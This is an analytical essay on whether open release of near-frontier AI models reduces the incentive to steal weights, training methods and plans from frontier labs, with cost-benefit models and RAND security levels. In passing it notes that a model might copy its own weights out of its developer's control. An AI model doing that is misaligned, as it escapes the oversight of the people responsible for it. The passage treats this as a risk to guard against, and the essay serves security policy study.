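# Does open release of near-frontier AI models change the incentive to spy on frontier labs?

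## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and what does an open release make public?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models are usually called labs. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download and run, and the best of these free models now come close to the best secret ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, alarmed Silicon Valley in July 2026 by approaching the performance of the leading American models. Labs are also targets for spies, and open release may affect the incentive to spy on them. A thief who can download a good model for free has less to gain from stealing a slightly better one, so some advocates of open release infer that it reduces espionage between rivals. Critics answer that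 thieves will turn to whatever the labs still keep secret, and that labs used to publishing may guard it badly. Judging between these views requires knowing what a lab holds that is worth stealing and how much of it an open release makes public.

### Weights and the frontier

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough computing power can run the model. Producing the weights requires data, research and months of computing on thousands of chips, and a thief who copies the file avoids those expenses. In a study of how labs could protect their weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

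Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running the model but not for training it, and their licence is restrictive. The report lists seven levels of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid programming interfaces, to the rare release that includes weights, data and code without conditions.

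The most important step on this scale is making the weights downloadable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that a developer can update the safety filters, cut off a user or switch the system off before this step, but not afterwards, because it cannot recall the copies. Nobody needs to steal weights that are already public, so RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of them.

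A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, released or not. A near-frontier model is some months behind. The best open-weight models have lately been near-frontier. Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind the best closed models. An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained, or is still training, and has not made available to the public in any form. Anthropic's Mythos was an example in the spring of 2026. Zhang notes that the company withheld it from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Since a model can exist for months before any customer sees it, a secret model's lead time starts when the model exists, not when it launches, and ends when somebody publishes open weights that match it.

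### What a spy could want

The most obvious target is the weights of a closed model that is already on sale. Customers have to pay for the model, the lab can monitor how they use it, and the model refuses some requests. Someone who steals the weights can avoid all of this. Stealing the weights of an unreleased model also gives the thief capabilities that nobody outside the lab has yet.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines training methods as the novel techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some are used in training itself, such as the architecture (the layout of the network) or a new way of cleaning data. Some improve a finished model, for example by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. Others make the model run faster or give better answers while it runs. Stolen weights can be used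 immediately, whereas a stolen method is not something the thief can run, but it can improve every model the thief builds later, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Finally, a spy can steal knowledge of a lab's plans and progress, such as how good its unreleased model is, when it will come out, and what the lab means to train next. Even without any code, this would be valuable to a rival deciding how much to spend or a government deciding how worried to be. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that put espionage on Silicon Valley's agenda. A listening device can't copy a weight file, but it can pick up plans, and methods too if people discuss them in the room.

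A typical open-weight release makes public the weights and part of the source code. These are two of the seven components into which *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system. The other five are computing hardware, data, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, and the people who do the work.

| What a spy could want | What a typical open-weight release publishes | What it leaves secret |
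|---|---|---|
| Weights of released models | The weights of the model in question | The weights of any model the lab offers only through an app or interface |
| Weights of unreleased models | Nothing | All of them, including a successor already in training |
| Training methods: architecture | Enough of the layout to run the model | Designs under test for later models |
| Training methods: code and data | Code for running the model | Usually the training code and the datasets |
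| Training methods: know-how | Whatever the lab chooses to describe in a technical report | Unwritten skill, and the record of experiments that failed |
| Plans and progress | How capable this model is | The abilities and timing of the next one |

The table describes the lab that makes the release. For every other lab, the middle column is empty. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, for example, none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's secrets became public. A rival's open release supplies a substitute for a closed lab's model. It can therefore affect the incentive to spy on that lab only by changing the added value of theft, meaning what a thief gains from a stolen model beyond what the best free one already gives.

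### Who would steal a model, and what for

In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists seven reasons for stealing a frontier model's weights and doubts several of them. The list is based on reasoning rather than past cases, because hardly any are on record. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts one leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing press reports about Meta and the French lab Mistral.

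A rival state has the most uses for a stolen model. It could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. If the model were unreleased and good at AI research, the state could use it to develop its own next model. Banerjee imagines an internal model that speeds up research fivefold, which could let a lagging country overtake the leader. A state might also sell copies to other governments. Banerjee mentions a price of $100 million or more but doubts that buyers would pay it while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Selling access to the public is the least promising use, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices, and the lab it stole from could respond by releasing a better model.

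States also have the largest budgets. On a scale that RAND devised and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse, a standard operation by a leading cyber power takes up to 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. The figures rise to 1,000 people and $1 billion for a handful of top priorities. A $10 million operation to steal Gemini Ultra would have cost about a twentieth of what the model reportedly cost to train.

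Rival companies have less use for stolen weights. A company that openly sold a stolen model would risk exposure, because the victim can train a model to respond to a secret passphrase and later test whether a suspected copy does too. Rivals would gain more from learning how to build such models. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little about this beyond the architecture, unless the lab trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee probably slightly underestimates how much weights reveal. One reader of the post objected that the architecture is itself informative, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

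Companies can also acquire a rival's capabilities without its weights by training their own model on the outputs of the rival's, a technique called distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of drawing billions of tokens (fragments of text) out of American models since at least late 2024. Whether this is theft is disputed. An open letter from the AI industry, published in July 2026 and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, defends distillation as a widely used technique and warns policymakers not to confuse legitimate development with misappropriation. The two positions are partly compatible, because much of the US agencies' complaint concerns hidden proxies and broken terms of use, which the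 passage Willison quotes does not defend.

A criminal group would want a model without safeguards, for fraud or hacking, or a copy to sell. On RAND's scale, the most capable of these groups have about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Ransom is another possible motive, which Banerjee leaves out. The sum would depend on what secrecy is worth to the lab, regardless of what the thief could do with the model. For misuse, a freely downloadable model is already a fair substitute, since its users can remove the safeguards too.

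Insiders have little money but a great deal of access. RAND puts them in the same class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists them among the most significant risks for the theft of weights and other intellectual property. It cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, including chip designs and training software. The stolen material covered methods and hardware, and the case is a reminder that insiders often work for somebody else. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that job seekers using false identities had targeted it and would continue to, and that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

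The ideological leaker wants to publish the model because they think nobody should keep it secret. Another lab's open model may not satisfy this leaker, who objects to the secrecy itself. Banerjee thinks activist hackers are very unlikely to manage such a leak unless attack outpaces defence so far that even weak groups can break into a lab. Banerjee also thinks governments are unlikely to try it, since they would face diplomatic consequences once the lab recognised its own model. The remaining entry on Banerjee's list is the model itself, which might copy its own weights to machines outside its developer's control. This is more an AI safety problem than an espionage one, and the supply of open models has no obvious effect on it.

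Labs do not plan for all these thieves equally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that one of Anthropic's security standards covered. The list includes activist hackers, criminals, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but it covers state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against a state that specifically targeted its weights.

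### Why the file is not enough

According to RAND, a thief who steals a model's weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture to run it, though the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. Holding one copy would then take ten chips, with no memory left over for running the model, and a criminal group could rent that many.

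Thieves differ in how heavily they can use a stolen model. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that ceiling, a billion tokens cost $5,000, which many criminals could afford. A trillion tokens a day, for a large public service or a state's army of automated researchers, would cost $5 million a day and require far more data centre capacity. The thousandfold difference between the two users holds whatever the price per token. A state short of chips can therefore make only modest use of a stolen model, even the best in the world, and the same shortage limits what it can do with a model it downloads for free. Anthropic says it does not advocate a ban on open weights as a category and wants policy to concentrate on powerful chips instead.

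### Ways of stealing

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort 44 ways of taking a lab's secrets into nine categories. Four concern software and passwords: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks through AI systems, human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or planting people), surveillance and interception, physical entry, and tampering with suppliers.

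The best way to steal a secret depends on what it is. Terabytes of model weights take time to move, and a lab can watch for them leaving. A training method may be stolen without copying a file, so a lab could secure its weights perfectly and still lose its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey a method. When asked about protecting methods, the specialists at their workshop consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern.

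## What do advocates of open weights say about espionage?

Advocates of open weights often bring up espionage, but they rarely discuss what would reduce the incentive to spy. Their remarks mix three claims. The futility claim is that rivals will steal the best models anyway, so secrecy only deprives everybody else. The devaluation claim is that publication leaves little worth stealing, because a thief can download something nearly as good. The calming claim is that openness eases the competition over secrets, which gives rivals less reason to spy on each other.

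Only the devaluation and calming arguments imply that open release would reduce spying. If secrecy is futile, spies are succeeding and have reason to continue. Well-known advocates nearly always make the futility claim, so a reader can easily learn whether they think secrecy works without learning whether openness reduces espionage.

### The futility claim

The best-known version of the argument comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In July 2024 Meta released a set of Llama models, the largest of which it called the first open model at the frontier, and Zuckerberg published a letter defending open release. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* reproduces his reply to the objection that this would give China the best American models. He wrote that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", that America's adversaries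 are great at espionage, and that most tech companies are far from operating in a way that would make theft harder. TIME quotes his conclusion that a world of only closed models would probably leave the leading ones to a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out.

Zuckerberg doesn't say in his letter that open release would make anyone less eager to steal models. He assumes that China wants American models, and his argument would be weaker if that demand were small. The argument is also about weights. A thumb drive can hold a model without its training methods, so the letter gives no reason to think that keeping those methods secret is futile.

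The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further in March 2024, in a quarrel on X with Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI. According to Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Andreessen took up the comparison to show that it was absurd. If AI in 2024 were like atomic technology in 1943, he argued, the labs would need security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead they had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and China could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He assumed that all such labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss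 cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes what he presented as the obvious conclusion, that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately. Andreessen then called every part of this absurd, arguing that AI is mathematics, not a nuclear weapon, and that companies and open-source developers should be free to pursue it.

Since the posts are a reductio, it is hard to tell how much of them Andreessen believes. The objections just listed concern the bomb and nationalisation, not the labs' security. Elon Musk took the claim about security at face value and replied that a state could certainly steal OpenAI's intellectual property with ease. Taken literally, the claim of nightly downloads fits poorly with what came later. US agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which is a laborious way to learn from a model if you already have its weights. However, Chinese intelligence may hold models that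 it doesn't share with Chinese companies.

Even if Andreessen's assumption is right, it does not show that publication would reduce espionage. A country that already receives everything each night gains nothing from a published copy and has no reason to stop spying. Khosla accepted that the labs needed better security but drew the opposite conclusion from Andreessen's, that the government should provide protection for the most advanced AI and require labs to have it. Poor security is at least as strong a reason to improve security as to publish the models.

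Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz has made a similar case. The show notes to Horowitz (2026), *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, call keeping secrets "always a delusion" on the grounds that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. The notes mention no theft by these employees, and their nationality is poor evidence of it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a different reason for thinking it futile to keep frontier models closed. Moomoo's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Clashes With Early OpenAI Investor Vinod Khosla* reports LeCun's view, from May 2024, that the worry about China getting hold of open frontier models is "misguided", because Chinese scientists and engineers are talented enough to innovate on their own. This argument would still apply if perfect security at every American lab made theft impossible. The strong Chinese open-weight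 models of 2026 have made it more plausible than it was in 2024, though some of their developers have been accused of distillation.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's open letter of 24 July that defended distillation, makes a milder version of the futility claim. More than 200 organisations signed it, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Google. It argues that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, because such models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It adds that concentrating AI in a few closed models makes this worse by creating a small number of single points of failure.

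This is mostly an argument about resilience. If a hospital, a bank and a ministry all depend on one closed model, one breach or breakdown hurts all three. The argument may also apply to theft, since a few models that everybody depends on are attractive targets, but the signatories do not make that connection. They also write that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and want targeted legal remedies, which suggests they think closed models still have something worth taking even when open weights are available.

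The letter also doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the signatures of OpenAI and Google as a sign of how little it commits anyone to. He thinks many of the signatories want free models because they sell what goes with them. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips, and customers who pay nothing for a model have more to spend on hardware. That motive helps explain why the letter has so much about competition and customer choice and so little about spies, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

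### Miotti's reply, and when it works

Responding to Zuckerberg's letter, Andrea Miotti, the director of the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free".

Miotti's reply does not rebut the strict claim that withholding a model is futile. If China is certain to get the model either way, publishing it gives China nothing extra, and startups and universities gain. The reply works only if theft is uncertain, is slow, or reaches fewer actors than publication does. All three are probably true, though how much each matters depends on the actor.

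Publishing a model raises every actor's chance of obtaining it to 100%, so it makes the least difference for the actors most likely to steal it. Suppose that five states with excellent spy services each have a 90% chance of stealing a closed model, and that fifty weaker governments and criminal groups each have a 2% chance. If the model stays closed, 5 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.02 = 5.5 of them can be expected to obtain it. If it is published, all 55 can. Leading spy states account for only 0.5 of the 49.5 holders that publication adds, and the other 49 are actors who would probably never have managed the theft. With these invented numbers, Zuckerberg's argument holds for China, but Miotti's holds for nearly everybody else.

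In comments to TIME, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, predicted that the most authoritarian states would repurpose models like Llama to hold on to power. Many such states could not mount a major operation against an American lab, but they can download open models without one.

Stolen weights would become as widely available as published ones if thieves shared their copies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, assumes that they would. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) describes models as "just a bunch of numbers" that people can easily copy and share with friends for free, and imagines stolen weights circulating on darknet sites. He concludes that trying to control the spread of models is "pointless and ineffective". A criminal might well sell copies this way. But a state that has gained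 a lead over its rivals through theft has good reasons to keep quiet, including the diplomatic cost that Banerjee mentions, so the most capable thieves are the least likely to publish the weights themselves.

People who download a model need chips to run it, just as thieves do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot's guidance for Kimi K3 recommends systems of 64 or more AI chips. Most people will therefore use the largest open models through cloud companies, which can check who their customers are, keep logs and limit use. This weakens Miotti's reply but doesn't refute it. Many of the 49 extra holders could not run the model on their own machines, though a determined group can still rent chips.

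In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey (2026) assumes that an actor without access to a closed model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, through theft, distillation, independent development, intermediaries or somebody else's release. The chance that the actor still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*). If the full model would give the actor a capability worth *q*, publishing it today adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to what the actor can expect to have after *t* years, an amount that shrinks over time.

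Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, or an average wait of about 13 months. The rate for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, is 0.70 a year, or about 17 months. Commey treats these rates as benchmark assumptions, not measurements. These rates imply the following chances of having a substitute under secrecy.

| Time since the model existed | Sophisticated adversary | Ordinary defender | Opportunist with no other route |
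|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% | About 0% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | About 0% |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | About 0% |

The first two columns support part of Zuckerberg's letter. Whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, secrecy gives the adversaries a relative advantage, and publishing a model that is equally useful to both sides adds more to the defenders' capability. After a year, publication adds 50% of the full capability to a defender and 39% to a sophisticated adversary. But the futility claim holds only if the adversary's gain is close to zero. At Commey's rates, the gain takes about three years to fall that far, by which time the model is obsolete.

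Miotti's reply depends mostly on the last column, which covers the opportunist. The opportunist, perhaps a small-time fraudster or an amateur hacker, has no spies and can't distill a frontier model, so publication adds practically the whole capability. Commey therefore weighs the defenders' gain against the gains of both kinds of attacker, plus the harm from being unable to recall the model. If we leave out that last harm and assume that a unit of capability does as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in a sophisticated adversary's, then after a year the good from publishing is 0.50 and the harm is 0.39 plus whatever the opportunists add. If a unit does a tenth as much harm in opportunists' hands, the total harm is 0.49, almost equal to the good. If it does as much harm as in a sophisticated adversary's hands, the total is 1.39 and publication looks like a mistake. So the dispute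 between Zuckerberg and Miotti depends largely on how dangerous amateurs are with a good model, which neither of them could settle by discussing Chinese espionage.

Commey's model adds up the rates of the different routes, so it can also be used to estimate how much theft contributes. Suppose theft accounts for 0.25 of the adversary's 0.95. Perfect security would then cut the rate to 0.70 and lengthen the average wait from about 13 months to 17. LeCun might call security futile if it gains a lab only about four months, but people who think a few months at the frontier are very valuable, now including Zuckerberg, would disagree.

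It is unclear whether theft is as easy as the futility claim requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, but warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove much, since skilled spies may leave no trace and victims may keep quiet. *AI Security Priorities* counts protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* agrees that the companies are currently failing, but calls the problem "quite solvable" because it needs no new fundamental science. If that is right, protecting weights is futile only at the labs' current level of security spending, which they could choose to raise.

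### The devaluation claim

Explicit claims that an open model makes a closed one less worth stealing are rare. Zuckerberg, Andreessen and LeCun do not make this claim in the statements above, and neither do the signatories of the July 2026 letter. The notes to a second podcast, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *The Fight Over Open Source AI*, present open source as critical for security but do not connect it to theft. The clearest statement of the claim comes from Banerjee, who writes about security and is not a campaigner for open weights. Banerjee doubts that governments would pay much for a stolen copy because, with open models so close behind, frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin", though unreleased models are a partial exception.

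Everhem's unsigned article *Why Chinas AI Theft is a Gift to the West* argues more bluntly that China has little reason to risk an espionage operation for the last 5% of a closed model's capacity if it can download a model with the other 95%. This is a weak source, and a small gap in overall capacity can include an important ability. Two models can score 95 and 100 on a test while only the better one can break into a well-defended network. A spy who wants that ability still has a reason to steal the better model.

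The reasoning behind the claim is still sound, and it shows that some of the alarm on the other side is overstated. *AI Security Priorities* warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 survey of the debate, puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the closed frontier and says that the gap has held for several years. A country that can download the open model would therefore gain about six months, rather than years, by stealing a released closed model.

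Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg dated 10 August 2026, partly supports the devaluation claim and partly weakens it. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy and absorb innovations within months. If so, a thief could often get the same thing legally by waiting. But he also writes that people always want the most advanced model, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". By that reasoning, a thief who waited half a year would give up something very valuable.

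The essay does not clearly refute the devaluation claim. Zuckerberg is talking about companies that compete for customers, where a lead is valuable because customers prefer the best product. A spy agency has no customers, and a thief who sold access openly would soon get caught, so most thieves would gain less from a lead than its commercial value suggests.

But Zuckerberg also applies the reasoning to states. He warns that any policy that slows American releases, even by a month, could put American leadership at serious risk while foreign models race ahead. A theft that moves a foreign lab forward by a month would narrow the lead just as much, so by his reasoning it is just as dangerous. He can still believe that open models are good for America, but if he thinks a month is decisive, he can't also believe that releasing a near-frontier model leaves little worth stealing.

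Other parts of the essay also imply that unreleased models are worth having. Zuckerberg proposes that labs give the US government intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of a model still in training) so that officials can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the model. This would be pointless if models already on the market could do the same job. He also describes a self-improving system that might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from each unit of electric power and then outweigh everyone else combined. In that scenario, the secret model's lead of a few months over the public one would decide the outcome.

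Meta's releases have moved away from its 2024 position. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). The August 2026 essay promises to resume releasing "some" open models. Muse Glimmer, the open model released the same day, is smaller than rivals' leading models and can run on a computer with a single graphics card, according to Reuters, although Zuckerberg said that bigger ones would follow soon. A model of this size is useful to many people, but it does little to reduce the value of a stolen frontier model.

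### The calming claim

Advocates who say that openness would defuse competition over secrets are even harder to find. Howard comes closest, in the 2023 essay against proposals to license frontier models. If a few companies keep the full models and everyone else gets a restricted service, Howard argues, everyone who cares about power and money "desperately needs to find a way to get full access". Howard predicts that some will spend $100 million or so to train their own model, while others will turn to blackmail, bribery and social engineering, or seek jobs inside the labs and the government departments that control them. Howard adds that large differences in power have historically led to violence.

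In Howard's account, restricting access to models creates the motive to steal them. Howard doesn't quite conclude that open release would remove the motive for espionage, and it would do so only in part. Howard worries about inequality between people who hold a full model and people who can only send it questions. A near-frontier open model ends that inequality for everyone with enough chips, because they can study the weights, retrain them and remove the safeguards. But whoever has the best model still has an advantage over those with the one from six months ago. Open release may therefore satisfy a researcher who wanted to look inside a model, but it won't satisfy a government that wants to be ahead of its rival.

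The essay's argument also works best if the most powerful models are open, which was never the case, even in 2023. Howard observes that the best open models that summer were about as good as the cheaper commercial models and worse than GPT-4. An argument for opening the most powerful models does not automatically apply to opening slightly weaker ones while developers keep their best models closed.

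Jordan makes a more explicit argument about racing in the forum post *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, which is about weak security rather than publication. If anyone could easily steal any model, Jordan argues, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so nobody would invest much in it, except perhaps as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. Jordan presents these as extremes and places the real world somewhere between them.

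Publishing every model would have much the same effect as everyone stealing every model, because nobody would keep a lead. But publication, unlike theft, requires the developer's consent. A lab that expects to gain from secrecy can keep its best model closed, and the race for that model continues however many older ones are free. The argument also has a consequence that most advocates of open weights would dislike. If publication took away the advantage of having trained a model, it would also take away much of the money for training the next one, including the next open one.

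Most of the advocates quoted here don't want a calmer competition. The signatories of the July 2026 letter praise open weights for creating rivalry among developers, cloud providers and chip makers. Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history and bases his hopes for safety on a balance of power, in which many people, companies and AI systems check one another. Such a balance can be stable, and it may be safer than having a single winner. But states balancing against each other want to know what the others have. Zuckerberg himself argues for openness and, in the same essay, for export controls to slow foreign labs down.

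## How does a free public model change the value of a stolen one?

The devaluation claim rests on the idea that a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. Training cost is therefore a poor guide to the value of stealing a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars and calls them attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to states. But a thief can already avoid most of that expense by downloading a free model, so theft saves only the cost of improving the free model to match the stolen one.

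### When theft pays

The thief's advantage lasts until somebody publishes weights as good as the stolen ones. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *v* the value to the thief of having the better model for one month instead of the free one. Let *T* be the lead time in months and *C* the cost of the attempt, including expected punishment. A successful theft is worth *v* × *T*, which is the added value of theft, and the thief bears the cost whether or not the attempt succeeds. Theft therefore pays when

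*q* × *v* × *T* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spy agency plans a standard operation costing $10 million, the top of RAND's range. It expects a 10% chance of getting caught, in which case sanctions would cost its country $500 million. The expected punishment is therefore $50 million, and *C* is $60 million. Suppose also that *q* is 0.3 and *v* is $50 million.

| Lead time (*T*) | Expected benefit (*q* × *v* × *T*) | Gain after subtracting *C* |
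|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $180 million | +$120 million |
| 4 months | $60 million | Zero |
| 2 months | $30 million | −$30 million |

The theft breaks even at a lead time of *C* / (*q* × *v*), or four months. If open-weight developers cut the lead from a year to two months, the theft becomes unprofitable without any lab improving its security, which is the strongest form of the devaluation claim.

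In the formula, *v* stays constant until an open model catches up and then drops to zero. In practice, several open models may appear before then, each a little closer to the stolen one. If *v* falls steadily to zero over the lead time, the added value is half of *v* × *T*, and the agency needs a lead of eight months to break even.

Spies may also come too late, since a standard operation can take up to a year and an open model may have matched the lab's by then. A short lead therefore favours spies already inside the lab, who can take each new model as it appears and always have a better one than the public has. At $50 million a month, three years of this would be worth $1.8 billion, even if each model's lead lasted only two months. A shorter lead would probably still reduce *v*, since the stolen model would not be as far ahead of the free one, but it would no longer limit how many months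 the spies benefit.

### What a month is worth

The example depends heavily on *v*, which nobody has measured. One yardstick is what customers pay for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic earned revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. An advantage worth $50 million a month is less than 1% of that. Revenue greatly overstates what a thief would gain, because Anthropic would keep some of its customers even with a slightly worse model, and a thief could not openly serve them with a stolen one. Sales are also the wrong measure for a government that wants the model for hacking or surveillance.

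Now suppose that *v* is $500 million and nothing else changes. At a lead of two months, the expected benefit is 0.3 × $500 million × 2 = $300 million, and the gain is $240 million. The break-even lead is only about 12 days. The gain is much smaller than the $1.74 billion it would be at a lead of 12 months, but the theft is still very profitable. A successful theft of this model with a two-month lead is worth $1 billion, compared with $600 million for the first model with a twelve-month lead. So a shorter lead may not reduce theft if models become more valuable at the same time.

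The most plausible candidate for such a high *v* is a model that speeds up AI research, like the one in Banerjee's example that makes researchers five times as productive. Suppose that a country spends $250 million a month on AI research and that the best free model already triples its researchers' output. A stolen model that multiplies their output by five would add research worth 2 × $250 million = $500 million a month. Such a budget is plausible. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. It also estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If the same split holds in 2026, OpenAI will spend about $2 billion a month on computing for research, eight times the imaginary country's entire AI research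 budget.

With a two-month lead, the thief gets ten months of research done instead of six. When an open model then catches up with the stolen one, the thief still has the results of those extra four months. This is the main reason to doubt that a short lead makes theft harmless. But the calculation probably overstates the gain for a country with few chips, because researchers who have ideas five times as fast still have to wait for computers to test them.

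Labs expect a lot from such models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that fails. This is a forecast, and it doesn't show that a thief could use the model equally well. Still, if the forecast is even roughly right, $50 million a month is far too low an estimate for the models that labs will most want to protect.

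### Why thieves respond differently

The same open release can deter one thief and barely affect another. The next table shows the expected gain from theft for four hypothetical thieves: a criminal group, a company and the two states from the examples above. The criminal group's costs are at the top of RAND's range for such groups. Most of the company's costs come from expected lawsuits and prosecutions.

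| Thief | *q* | *v* per month | *C* | Gain at 12 months' lead | At 6 months | At 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 0.02 | $5m | $1m | +$0.2m | −$0.4m | −$0.8m |
| Rival company | 0.1 | $40m | $30m | +$18m | −$6m | −$22m |
| State that wants a tool for hacking | 0.3 | $50m | $60m | +$120m | +$30m | −$30m |
| State that wants to speed up AI research | 0.3 | $500m | $60m | +$1,740m | +$840m | +$240m |

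Theft stops being worthwhile for the criminals and the company first, and it always remains worthwhile for the state with a research programme. The numbers are invented, but the order is probably right, because criminals can often make do with a free model, while a state that wants to overtake its rivals needs a better one.

Security also stops the weaker thieves first. RAND describes five levels of security. The third can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fourth most standard operations by leading states. The fifth is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve it. So good security would keep out most of the thieves whom a free model deters most easily. At a lab with poor security, however, a free model may prevent thefts by criminals that the lab's security would not.

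A free model reduces what buyers will pay for a stolen one, so insiders motivated by money have less incentive to steal. Extortion also becomes less profitable, because a lab has less reason to pay someone who threatens to publish its model if an equivalent will be free in two months. The lab may still pay to avoid embarrassment.

When a thief decides that a model is not worth stealing, its next move depends on how else it could use the money. A criminal group can keep its million dollars or spend it on another kind of fraud. It has no particular reason to attack AI labs, so it may give up on them. A spy agency usually has an annual budget and a trained team that it will pay regardless, so it chooses whichever target is the best use of that team. The team can have just as much work even if one target becomes much less valuable.

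Suppose an agency has enough people for one major operation a year. It expects a benefit of $180 million from stealing the weights of a lab's released model, $100 million from stealing the lab's training methods and $80 million from stealing a jet engine design, all at similar cost. It steals the weights. Then a better open model cuts the lab model's lead over open models from 12 months to two, and the expected benefit from the weights falls to $30 million. The agency switches to the training methods, a case of displacement, and the lab faces as many spies as before. If the jet engine design had been worth $120 million, the agency would have switched to that instead, and the open release would have reduced spying on AI. If spying brings back little, the government may also eventually cut the agency's budget.

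Training methods are a plausible next target for spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country that stole all the methods of a lab eight months ahead could get twice as much out of its existing chips. An open-weight release would give the country only part of that gain.

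### The cost of running a stolen model

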